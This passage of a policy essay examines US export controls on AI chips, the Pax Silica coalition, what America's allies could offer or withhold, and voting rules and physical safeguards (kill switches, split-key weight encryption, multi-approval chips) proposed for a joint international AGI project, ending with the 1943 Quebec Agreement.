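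Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Commerce Department's measure for chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

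A rough calculation shows how low the limit is for frontier training. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common training format, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 750 chips would need about two years to reach Belfield's figure for GPT-4, and a century to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold at which Forethought's draft treaty would require the project's approval. A Chinese company could still use 750 chips to fine-tune models or to run models for customers.

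Splitting a training run among several sites would probably not get round the limit, because the threshold also applies to linked data centres. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes these as including sites that share resources or balance workloads. The rule also covers intermediaries that train or provide models for a Chinese company.

The controls still apply after delivery. If a data centre installs chips for permitted customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it will need authorisation for the change, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters must review how a data centre checks who owns its customers, and a refusal to provide this information counts as a warning sign. In effect, the United States is asking foreign data centres to help enforce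 the controls on their own customers.

The Commerce Department will review applications case by case, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes, so the rule is not a complete ban. It also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use. Data centres that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so it is too early to know how well the rule works.

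Several of the previous day's signatories were affected. Exporters now need a licence to ship any advanced chips to Singapore, as they do for Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Department cited a higher-than-normal risk that chips would be diverted. Recipients in those countries that are headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly, but Singaporean companies have no such exemption.

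Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list, with an exception for preapproved entities. Other law firms name only the five countries, perhaps because exports to most of the Middle East already needed a licence. Holland & Knight also warns that Israeli chip designers cannot obtain the "authorized" status that makes it easier to have their chips manufactured, and that those the Commerce Department has not already approved individually face immediate disruption.

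On Sunday the United States called Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates aligned partners, and on Monday it issued a rule that treated their companies as possible channels for smuggling. The two positions are compatible, because chips can still be smuggled through a partner's territory. But Washington imposed the binding measure alone, at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, and none of the proposed working groups took part.

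The rule formally repealed the diffusion rule, including its never-enforced control on model weights. This leaves an odd gap in any plan to build a lead through export controls, because a rival that copied the weights would need far fewer chips.

### What separates Pax Silica from a joint project

Pax Silica has no binding export controls. The European Commission confirmed that the original declaration is not legally binding, according to a Euronews report cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. A member that sold restricted equipment to China would break no law unless its own export law prohibited the sale.

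Allied governments can agree on binding rules when they want to. New EU controls on data-centre chips and chipmaking equipment took effect on 20 November. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) explains how they came about. States usually agree on such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members set common lists by consensus, but Russia, a member, had reportedly blocked controls on emerging technologies. EU governments therefore accepted matching commitments outside the consensus process, and the Commission wrote them into EU law. Exporters across the EU now follow one list, although national authorities still decide on each licence.

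This is a better model for the first step of the plan than either Pax Silica declaration. It produced technical thresholds that courts and customs officers can apply, and it worked without an opponent's agreement. But it took years, and it covers only the goods, so it doesn't give European governments any control over what Americans do with the chips they buy.

There is also little shared money. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor infrastructure, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full amount would cover only a fraction of the cost of one large AI supercomputer, and all of it would go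 to the supply chain, with none for training a model.

The State Department has offered up to $50 million for the most concrete project, a cargo-checking system that will start in Panama. The system would verify shipments cryptographically and speed up qualifying cargo. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, argues that tracking shipments in real time could also help governments enforce export controls on chips. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract. Bean supports the initiative but finds few tangible results so far, and he thinks partners will lose interest without clear benefits.

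Securing land has also been difficult, and a government that signs a declaration may still struggle to deliver a site. The Philippines has joined Pax Silica and would host an industrial hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people there were protesting against the plan when the San Francisco Declaration was signed.

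The partners diverged on sharing models this year. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order made no exception for Pax Silica members, whose representatives met in Washington the same month. A State Department representative told The National that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies could go together. The order meant that allies could not count on access even as customers. Under a joint project, they would own part of the model, and one member could not lawfully shut the others out.

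The coalition also has no decision procedure, as neither declaration provides for votes, a secretariat or a way to settle disputes. A working group cannot stop the United States from licensing a sale or ordering a company to cut off users. Bean describes Pax Silica as a hub-and-spoke arrangement that combines a common declaration with separate agreements between the United States and each partner. This is quick to build and easy to adapt, but the partners bargain with Washington one at a time and so have less leverage than they would together.

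### Signs that the coalition is weakening

A chip coalition can fail even if no member leaves. If enough chips and chipmaking machines still reach the excluded state, it never faces the shortage that was supposed to push it to negotiate.

Smuggling is the hardest sign to measure because successful cases stay hidden. The Commerce Department's list of five diversion risks shows that it takes the problem seriously, and one of the five belongs to the coalition. The Vanguard USA reported that the rule came out amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that the US government had reportedly considered blacklisting. Those allegations concern one company and don't show how much smuggling happens overall. More useful evidence may come from Malaysia, where the trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power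 use. Officials could then compare the electricity a site draws with the number of chips it has declared.

Side deals are easier to see. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them, to stop them from buying through subsidiaries. In November, after trade talks with China, it suspended the new rule for a year, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026. The deal showed the allies that Washington would trade away a security control in talks that did not include them.

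The clearest conflict is over sales that one member allows and another wants to stop. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June, the same week his government lobbied there against a bill that would let the United States block some of ASML's sales to China. By December, Congress was adding the bill, the MATCH Act, to the annual defence authorisation. The act would further restrict sales of immersion machines to Chinese customers and the servicing of machines they already have. The Netherlands and France strongly oppose it, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026).

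Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so the allies could reduce the output of factories that China has already equipped by ending servicing, which a ban on new sales would not do. The Dutch would bear most of the cost, and the United States is in a poor position to ask that of them while it licenses H200s. An H200 has about 16,000 units of processing performance, well over twice that of the 6,000-unit chips that already required an EU export licence. Both governments restrict exports to China, but each makes exceptions for its own leading company.

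In early December ASML, Airbus, Siemens and five other European companies launched a coalition to reduce Europe's reliance on both the United States and China. ASML, which controls the narrowest chokepoint in the chip supply chain, already owns about 11% of the French AI developer Mistral, and the two plan to build computing capacity in Europe for training models. If they succeed, ASML will have a stake in a rival to the American laboratories, and the Dutch government will have less reason to follow American export policy without a share of control in return.

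## What the United States and its allies can offer and withhold

The United States and its allies would bargain over the terms of a consortium, and each side's share would depend on its outside option, meaning what it could get if it refused the deal. The United States could let its companies carry on alone or start a national project. The allies could keep buying access to American models or try to build their own.

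Suppose, using invented numbers, that a joint project would be worth 100 to its members, while the United States could get 70 alone and the allies 10. A deal would create an extra 20. If the two sides split that equally, the United States would get 80 and the allies 20. Now suppose the allies could reduce what the United States would get alone to 50 by withholding chipmaking equipment. A deal would then create an extra 40, and the allies' share would rise to 30. But Washington could respond by threatening to withdraw military protection. If losing that protection would leave the allies at minus 20 without a deal, an equal split of the gains would give them only 15, less than the 20 they would get if neither side made threats. A threat helps the side that makes it only if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than itself.

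### What each side could replace

A resource gives lasting leverage if the other side would need years to replace it. Leverage also depends on how soon a cut-off would hurt, because a government that expects decisive progress in AI within two years may ignore a shortage that is five years away. The table gives rough judgements of both times, since nobody has tested them.

| Resource | Main holders | How fast the other side could replace it | How soon a cut-off would hurt |
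|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | Netherlands, with German optics | A decade or more | After a year or more |
| Advanced fabrication | Taiwan, South Korea | Years, and only in part | Within months |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Years | Within months |
| Sites and electricity | Canada, France, Scandinavia | One to a few years | Gradually |
| Researchers | Britain, Canada and others | Quickly, by hiring them one at a time | Within months |
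| Money | All the allies | Quickly, from private investors | Hardly at all |
| AI chip design | United States | Years | At once, for a new project |
| Frontier models and computing capacity | United States | Years | At once |
| Military protection | United States | A decade or more | At once in a crisis |

The allies are strongest in chipmaking. The United States has paid large subsidies to bring production home, but Belfield thought in 2024 that their effect was unclear, since TSMC planned to keep its most advanced capacity in Taiwan. If South Korea cut off memory supplies, AI chip output would fall as soon as stocks ran out, because every chip needs new memory. A Dutch ban on new sales of lithography machines would mainly stop factories from expanding, because machines already delivered work for years.

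Allies' money is a much weaker contribution. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* forecasts that five American technology companies will spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, and CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* finds that data centres have no trouble attracting private capital. Allies with spare electricity and fast permits have more to offer. The Carnegie Endowment estimated in June that a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than doubling its electricity price would.

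How much AI talent the allies can offer is hard to judge. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published at Oxford, reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count would include a Canadian who has worked in California for twenty years, as well as people from countries that no one proposes as founders. An ally could appeal to its researchers abroad to come home, but American laboratories can keep making them better offers.

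The United States' most notable asset is computing capacity. Abecassis and colleagues cite records of AI clusters from October 2025, in which the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 combined. The allies could narrow the gap only by buying more American chips. They would also want American coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software with little supervision. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours that a new laboratory without these agents would fall behind from the start, and that Chinese open models would be a poor substitute.

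### Why Washington might share a project

Forethought divides the reasons into carrots and sticks. It lists cost-sharing first among the carrots, and Belfield also puts it first. He expects governments to borrow the money. If several did, each would owe less, and lenders might charge lower interest because their risk would be spread across several governments.

How much this is worth to Washington depends on future costs, and forecasts of those costs differ widely. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Abecassis and colleagues project $6.6 billion for a leading run in 2028, on a cluster costing $20.6 billion. At their growth rates, those figures would reach about $38 billion and $74 billion by 2030, which the largest American companies could pay by themselves. They warn that their method has serious limitations, and their forecast is well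 below several others they list.

The allies' control of supply is a better reason to include them. The United States can already stop many foreign factories from supplying China, but it has no similar power to make ASML or TSMC build more capacity. Forethought suggests that a joint project could promise to buy very large numbers of chips so that these companies could safely expand. In return, the project would get chips first when they were scarce, and its suppliers would agree not to sell to countries that broke its rules.

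A shared project might also recruit better than a national one. Forethought thinks foreign researchers could become reluctant to help one country dominate the world, and some Americans might not want to work for their own government's project. Recruits would also have to accept strict security. At government sites, according to Belfield, this involves windowless rooms, no personal devices, limits on foreign travel, and vetting that covers debts and sexual preferences. People may accept this more readily for a project they consider legitimate.

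Belfield's last argument is that allies would help Washington show peaceful intent. He thinks an adversary that cannot win the race can accept American dominance, negotiate, or try to coerce the United States with measures ranging from sanctions to strikes. Members of a joint project would have to tell one another about training runs anyway, so they could easily give Beijing advance notice of them, as he recommends. This would work only if Beijing believed the allies were independent enough to object to an attack, which is doubtful if they depend on Washington for their defence.

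In exchange for these gains, the United States would have to share benefits and listen to other governments. It would also give foreign spies more people to recruit. Klaus Fuchs, who passed the secrets of the American atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union, was a British citizen. Belfield expects the United States to limit these drawbacks by making the final decisions itself and only consulting the other governments, which could still withdraw.

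The value of a deal also depends on what American leaders believe about AI. If they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, Forethought expects them to care mostly about sharing costs. They would accept much more if they expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that decades of progress take a year or two. Forethought thinks this belief would make a joint project more likely, but that leaders are more likely to hold the first view.

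### Whether the allies could carry out their threats

Forethought lists ways for allies to put pressure on the United States that go well beyond withholding lithography machines or supplying China. Allies could forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects or close their markets to American AI products. They could buy as many chips as possible and refuse to use them outside an international project. Some could threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Forethought admits that such pressure is far from likely today, but argues that governments would act differently if they thought AGI was close and feared losing all their power to whoever built it.

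The paper adds that the allies' threats may not need to be very credible, because its proposal asks little of Washington, which would still control most decisions. This is true, but the allies would need more credible threats to win real control.

Japan and South Korea are the hardest cases. They make much of the memory, materials and equipment that a chip embargo would have to cover, but they rely on the United States for protection against China and North Korea. Belfield doubts that they could defend themselves if Washington threatened to leave, or that Britain or France would extend their nuclear guarantees to East Asia. Leaving would hurt the United States too, since it would lose bases and expose the factories its AI companies depend on. But Washington could impose many smaller penalties, such as tariffs or slower arms deliveries, and South Korea could not answer each one by stopping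 memory exports.

Restricting access to markets is more believable, because governments already set conditions for products sold on their territory. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary by LaForge and Orr, who want countries including India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the EU members to admit only AI companies that accept safety tests and independent audits. If the companies refused, firms in those countries would lose the best models. Restricting market access also suits a demand for safety rules better than a demand for joint ownership, which an American company cannot grant without its government.

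### A frontier project without the United States

The allies' alternative to a deal with the United States would be much better if they could build frontier AI themselves. Belfield sketches a project that combines Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Even if the allies never caught up, withholding these resources would slow an American project. He considers the allied project very much a second choice for the allies, useful mainly for persuading Washington to include them.

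Abecassis and colleagues treat it as a goal in its own right. They propose a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with considerable talent, data and computing infrastructure that are too small to stay at the frontier alone. They don't list members or give a total budget. Their case for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people use it, so ten countries can share one training run, while the cost of running the model grows with each country's users.

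The computers would come largely from projects already under way. The Jupiter supercomputer in Germany has 24,000 AI processors, and when Abecassis and colleagues wrote, the EU planned to have five "gigafactories", each with over 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. They value the EU's commitments at more than €20 billion. They concede that the plan assumes continued access to American chips and that the partnership could not match American spending in the short term. It would have to compete through better methods and by making AI reliable enough for sensitive uses. They point to Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which came near the frontier on smaller budgets.

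Leicht thinks a serious attempt would cost far more. His essay *The Moonshot* (2026) appeared in June, just after the American order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models. In the 80,000 Hours interview he put the cost at $500 billion over four years, with about three million Nvidia Blackwell chips, and called these figures educated guesses. Much of the difference arises because Abecassis and colleagues price one training run and one cluster, while Leicht prices four years of competing with the leading American laboratories.

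They also disagree about how close to the frontier a partnership needs to be. Abecassis and colleagues believe one that never took the lead would still make its members richer, safer and harder to coerce. Leicht considers a world in which a few months' lead brings growing economic and military advantages and Washington cannot be relied on to share its models. In that world, a project that always arrived four months late would cost nearly as much as a leading one and leave its members just as exposed.

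His project would copy an American AI company, with governments funding one private-style laboratory and leaving its researchers alone. Each country would appoint a single official to deal with it. He would like the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and, if possible, Taiwan to take part. He expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to prefer their own arrangements with Washington, so the likely core is the EU, Canada and Australia. That core would have ASML but not the leading chip factories or memory makers.

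Leicht estimates that starting the project six months later would add at least $100 billion to its cost, because chips would be scarcer and the American companies further ahead. He does not expect the project to happen, and prefers a cheaper alternative, in which allies host data centres for American AI companies in exchange for the same access to models that American customers get. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises Leicht's essay but warns that it could become an argument for doing nothing.

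European governments have since made several decisions, all on a smaller scale. The European Future AI Initiative expects private partners to provide €800 million of its resources over five years. Libnanews reports that the initiative wants to work on models of the physical world, simulation and tools for scientific research, so its laboratory may never compete with the large general-purpose models. AMD, an American chip designer, is one of the initiative's founding partners.

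In November the EU announced a fund for AI, quantum computing and other critical technologies with a target of €50 billion, according to WAM's *EU plans €50 billion investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026). The EU now plans seven gigafactories, up from five, and the Commission is mobilising about €30 billion for them, The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports. If each meets the minimum of 100,000 H100 equivalents that the think tank interface gives for the original five, the seven together would have roughly a tenth of the computing power Leicht calls for, since a Blackwell chip does more than twice the work of an H100. They would also serve many users, so a joint laboratory could not count on exclusive use. EU leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027. For now, the allies' outside option is still mostly to buy from the Americans.

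### Bargaining as a bloc

Forethought wants the other democracies to form a coalition before they approach the United States. Many of them offer things that the United States could get elsewhere. If Canada asked for a share of control in return for hydroelectric power, an American company could build its data centre in Norway, which might ask only for the investment. A common position would stop the allies from undercutting each other in this way. It would also spread the burden of confronting the United States, which each ally would rather leave to another government even though all would benefit from a check on American power.

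America's allies have historical reasons to agree on terms before they contribute anything. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and Belfield notes that the United States kept them out of its decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war. Leicht recalls a milder case from December 2025, when the United States brought food safety standards into talks on a technology agreement with Britain. ECFR's *Capability club* cites such demands as a reason for Europe, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia to pool their efforts.

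Washington could break up a bloc by making private offers to individual members. Leicht's example is a package of data-centre investment and relief from export controls for Britain, which London might find hard to refuse. His remedy is to make members hand over most of their contributions of money, staff and facilities at the start, with no right to take them back. This would hold the bloc together, but a treasury that doubts the project is unlikely to agree to it.

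The members would also have to agree on what they wanted. South Korea might settle for reliable access to models, while France wants an industry of its own. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests they might all want any superintelligence to refuse to help the United States or China strip them of power. They could press for that without owning any of the project, though they would need a way to check that the developer had kept its word.

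### What the Netherlands could demand

The Netherlands has the strongest bargaining position of any ally, because no other country can supply ASML's most advanced machines. In return for joining a consortium, it could ask for a guaranteed supply of AI chips, access to the project's models on the same terms as the United States, and a say in how the project used those models.

The Dutch government's most obvious threat is to refuse export licences for ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Refusing them only for the United States would hurt Intel and the factories TSMC runs in Arizona, but TSMC could still make Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. To slow American AI, the Dutch would also have to stop deliveries to Taiwan, punishing a government that had no part in the dispute. Even then, the effect would be slow unless ASML also stopped maintaining the machines already installed, and the resulting shortage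 would hurt European chip buyers too.

Either step would badly hurt the Netherlands. ASML would lose its biggest customers. ASML also makes the light source for these machines in San Diego, so Washington could halt their production by blocking that one component. Leicht also expects the United States to retaliate elsewhere, for example by cutting intelligence cooperation or support for Ukraine. Selling the machines to China instead would require the same American component and would strengthen a state that the Netherlands regards as a security risk.

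A full embargo would therefore probably hurt the Dutch more than the Americans, at least in the first year. An exchange looks more promising. Leicht suggests that the allies keep expanding their output of chipmaking equipment and reserve it for the American side, which would sell them a share of the finished chips. The Netherlands could start by offering tighter limits on selling and servicing ASML's older immersion machines in China, which Washington already wants. ASML would lose Chinese revenue, but the Dutch government would get chips or access to models in return. It would have to act soon, because if Congress passes the MATCH Act, the United States will be able to impose many of those limits without offering anything in exchange.

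## Dividing votes and keeping the United States to the bargain

Even if allies negotiated good terms with the United States, they could lose them after the project built AGI. The United States might then need their contributions much less, and with at least half the computers on its territory, it could gain a great deal by taking the system for itself. The allies can foresee this, so they would have trouble believing an American president's promise to share control, even a sincere one. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The proposals try to solve it with voting rules, which set what members may do, and physical safeguards, which limit what a member could do if it broke the rules.

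### Four ways to reach a decision

Under consensus, every member has a veto. Belfield gives the UN Security Council as the model, but only its five permanent members have a veto. NATO is a closer match, because all its members must agree. Consensus would protect the allies best, since New Zealand could stop a decision as easily as Germany, but it is also the slowest rule. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) finds that states readily join bodies that decide by consensus and comply well with their decisions, but that these bodies have difficulty deciding anything. That could be dangerous for a project that might have only days to deal with a badly behaved model. The overview is a rough guide, as its author spent about 20 hours on it and took much of its information from conversations with language models.

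Each state has one vote in the General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a simple majority decides. This rule lets votes pass quickly and gives small allies far more influence than their contributions would earn them. Any five of Forethought's nine founding countries could outvote the United States and the other three, which the United States would be unlikely to accept. Governments rejected weighted voting when they set up the International Seabed Authority to prevent conflict over deep-sea mining, and the United States stayed out.

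The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank give every member a few basic votes and allocate the rest by economic size or financial contribution. Voting by contribution is about as fast as giving each state one vote, and it attracts powerful countries, but it gives weaker members little protection, and according to Forethought they comply less well. Many organisations therefore require more than a simple majority for important decisions. At ITER, a fusion project that includes the United States and China, the EU has about 45% of the votes and each other member about 10%, yet the budget, new members and amendments require unanimity. A high threshold can also protect the largest member. Amendments at the IMF need 85% of the votes, and only the United States has enough to block them alone.

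Belfield thinks a joint AI project would probably use none of these rules, because each risks deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects the United States to consult the others and then decide, which would be the fastest arrangement but would give the allies no formal power. The weight of their objections would depend on how much the United States would lose if they left. An ally that had already handed over its research and sent its best people to an American laboratory could take little with it if it left.

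### What the United States accepted in Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) bases its proposed voting system on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded in 1964. Intelsat's members voted in proportion to their expected use of the satellites, estimated from international telephone traffic. Long-distance calls within a country also counted, which helped the United States because of its calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the agreement guaranteed it at least 50.5%.

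On fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so the United States had to win over at least one European government. If the members could not agree within 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5%. The support of the three non-European allies was then enough, so the Europeans could only delay such a decision. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

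The United States kept this bargain even when it became less favourable. The members had promised to negotiate a permanent agreement. When it took effect in 1973, it capped the American vote at 40% and took management of the system away from an American company. But the Americans had expected their technological lead to shrink, and had agreed to give up influence later in exchange for control over the early choices. With AGI, the American lead might grow as the project succeeded. Forethought recognises that the United States may then be less willing to accept the same trade, and leaves open whether anyone could enforce an agreement against a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

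### Forethought's vote shares

In the proposed "Intelsat for AGI", votes follow equity, meaning ownership shares in the project. Forethought divides the equity as follows:

- 52% goes to the United States.
- 15% goes to the other eight founders together.
- 10% is reserved for states in good standing, those that keep to the limits on training and on hostile acts. Half of this is split equally between countries and half by population.
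- 23% is for sale in stages to later members, including companies and individuals, but only countries can vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority. The United States has 52% of the votes, so it can pass or block these decisions alone.

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine), so any four founders can block one. If every share carried a vote, the United States would also need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two thirds of the votes. The other founders together have 15, so an American proposal that all nine founders supported would only just pass without votes from non-founders.

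The draft treaty would require two thirds of the votes for a long list of major decisions. These include choosing the company that builds the system, releasing model weights, excluding would-be members, changing the treaty and setting a safety policy for AI development. The list also includes limits on the model's specification, the document that sets out how the AI should behave. One purpose of these limits is to prevent an AI from being loyal to a single country or person.

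When to deploy a model is also on the list, but the draft does not define deployment. If it means only release to customers, the United States could decide by simple majority to use an unreleased model inside the project to speed up AI research, unless the safety policy forbade it. That could be the most important decision of all, because a model that greatly sped up research might give whoever directed it an advantage long before its release.

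### Where the voting rules fail

The shares add up to 100%, but they may not all carry votes. Companies can buy some or all of the 23% but cannot vote. It is also unclear whether countries would vote with the reserved 10%, because a board seat requires more than 1% of the investment, and states in good standing need not invest anything. Forethought does not calculate how this affects the two-thirds rule. The table shows the effect, assuming the project counts only shares that can vote.

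| Who can vote | Shares with votes | American share of the votes | Can the United States reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders, states in good standing, and governments that bought the whole 23% | 100 | 52% | No |
| Founders and states in good standing, after companies bought the whole 23% | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The result in the second row is fragile, because the American share would fall below two thirds if governments bought slightly more than one of the 23 points. In the third case, governments would have to buy more than 11 for that to happen. The United States would also be above two thirds before the project sold any of these shares, which is when the members would be choosing a developer and writing the model's specification.

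In the main text of the proposal, the separate condition about founders would still protect the allies, since the United States would need five other founders to agree. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the votes. Under that text, the United States could make every major decision alone in the second and third rows, including amending the treaty to change the voting rules.

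Even if governments bought all 23%, the draft treaty would leave the other eight founders weak, because their 15% of the votes is far short of the third they would need to block a decision. The United States could get the 14.7 points it lacks from later buyers and states in good standing, which together have 33, and overrule all eight. A few rich latecomers could settle what the model was allowed to do by trading their votes for a favour elsewhere.

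Both faults look like oversights in an early draft, and the founders could correct them easily. The treaty could repeat the condition about founders and protect it from amendment. It could also require two thirds of all equity, whether or not it carried a vote, so that the United States would always need 14.7 percentage points from other governments. These changes would make the voting rules fairer but would not stop an American president from ignoring a vote.

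### Physical safeguards

The physical safeguards are meant to reduce the benefit of breaking a promise. Forethought proposes three, and Belfield describes a fourth in his plan for controlling chip exports.

The first is to divide the data centres, with half the project's computing capacity in the United States and half in other founding countries. What each site does matters as much as its size, because if the American sites trained new models and the foreign ones only ran them for customers, the United States would always have the newest model on its own territory.

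The second is a kill switch for the data centres, to which the leaders of every founding state would have access. If any one leader could use it, a single nervous, bribed or hacked government could stop the project. Requiring several leaders to act together might give a member that wanted to seize the computers enough time to disconnect the switch. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the same note, acknowledges that the United States might well refuse a shared switch. It suggests a milder arrangement in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

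The third is to encrypt the model weights and give each founder a share of the key, so that nobody could read the weights unless six of the nine agreed. Forethought mentions Shamir's Secret Sharing, which can split any secret number, such as an encryption key. If two people must cooperate to recover the key, the project draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value and gives each person one point on the line. Together they can redraw the line and read off the key. One person alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. To require six founders, the project would instead use a polynomial of degree five, a curve that takes six points to determine. Each of the nine founders would get one point, and any five together would still learn nothing about the key.

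The fourth is a chip that needs several approvals before it will work on a large training run. Each member would have a secret digital signature. The operator would submit a description of the run, the members would sign it if they agreed, and the chip would check the signatures before starting the run. In Belfield's version all the parties must approve, so each has a veto. A thief who took the chips could not use them for another large run without the members' signatures.

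| Safeguard | Closest thing in use today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Divided data centres | Companies run AI data centres in many countries | A frontier project whose sites belong to several governments |
| Shared kill switch | Operators can cut the power or disable machines remotely | A switch that several governments control |
| Weights encrypted in parts | Organisations have split encryption keys for decades, including those that protect the internet's address system | A frontier model whose key several governments share |
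| Chips that need several approvals | Some AI chips check the signatures on their own control software and encrypt data in memory | A chip that refuses a training run until several parties sign; this was still in research and development in 2024, and none appears to be on sale |

Key splitting is therefore the most mature of the four, and the chips are the least mature. No government appears to use any of them to share control of a frontier model.

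### If the host state seizes the site

Suppose the project has just trained an AGI system and American federal agents seize its data centres in the United States. The allies would still have the foreign sites, but the US government would have half the project's computers. Forethought wants the project to fund training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so even half its capacity might exceed anything outside the project. The government could also use American companies' commercial data centres.

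Splitting the key would help only if the model was switched off. A chip has to work with decrypted weights, so agents who found the system running might copy the weights from its memory. Chips that encrypt their memory would make this harder, but a government with physical possession of the chips, expert engineers and plenty of time might still manage it. The government might also have secretly copied the weights months earlier, perhaps with help from the American company that trained the model.

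A kill switch and a split key would therefore work best together. The switch would shut down the computers and clear the decrypted weights from their memory, and the agents could not restart the model without parts of the key from five other governments. But the switch would have to act first, and if it needed a signal from abroad, the agents could cut the cables before entering the building. The project could make the chips stop unless they regularly received fresh permission, so that cutting the cables would shut them down. An ordinary network failure could then stop the project too.

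Chips that need several approvals would prevent the agents from starting a new training run, as long as the lock held. The United States would be unusually well placed to break it, because American companies design the leading chips and write the software that controls them. A court might order the designer to issue an update that removed the lock. The allies would have to inspect the design themselves and make sure nobody could change it later without their signatures.

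The location of the computers also affects how easily outsiders could steal the model. Belfield wants the clusters in the United States, with American security agencies in charge of the buildings, networks and staff. He argues that scattered sites cost more and are harder to protect. In one experiment he cites, a small language model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was spread out. His arrangement would probably protect better against Chinese spies, but one government would control the site and the guards and have legal authority over the chip designer. Forethought's arrangement protects the allies better from the United States but gives spies more places to attack.

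Washington would have its own objection to the split key. Nothing can pass a vote without the United States, but any six of the nine founders can unlock the weights. Six allies with their parts of the encrypted model and enough chips could therefore run it against American wishes. An American negotiator would surely demand that every unlocking require the American part. The allies could agree and still keep their own protection, because the United States would still need five of them to unlock the model.

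All four safeguards would give the allies time, but none could protect them permanently, because American researchers would remember how they had built the system and could train another. How much this matters depends on the speed of AI progress. If AI systems quickly improved their successors, a few months of sole control might decide the outcome. If progress was slower, the United States would still need Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory chips, so the allies could punish a seizure. Forethought now gives more weight to the slower case than when it first wrote the note. Slower progress would make the bargain easier to enforce, but Forethought also cites it as one reason it has become more hesitant about having an international project at all.

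### How Britain and Canada lost access to the bomb

The United States has shut partners out of a strategic project before. In the *Quebec Agreement* of 19 August 1943, reprinted by Atomic Archive, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to combine British and American work on the atomic bomb, which they called "Tube Alloys". They reasoned that pooling resources would be faster than building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic. Each country promised never to use the weapon against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent.

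The agreement also created a Combined Policy Committee in Washington to oversee the work. The Canadian minister C. D. Howe received a seat at Churchill's suggestion (letter to Canada's prime minister, Churchill Archives Centre, 1943). On paper, Britain had a veto over the use of the bomb, and both junior partners had seats on the project's governing body.

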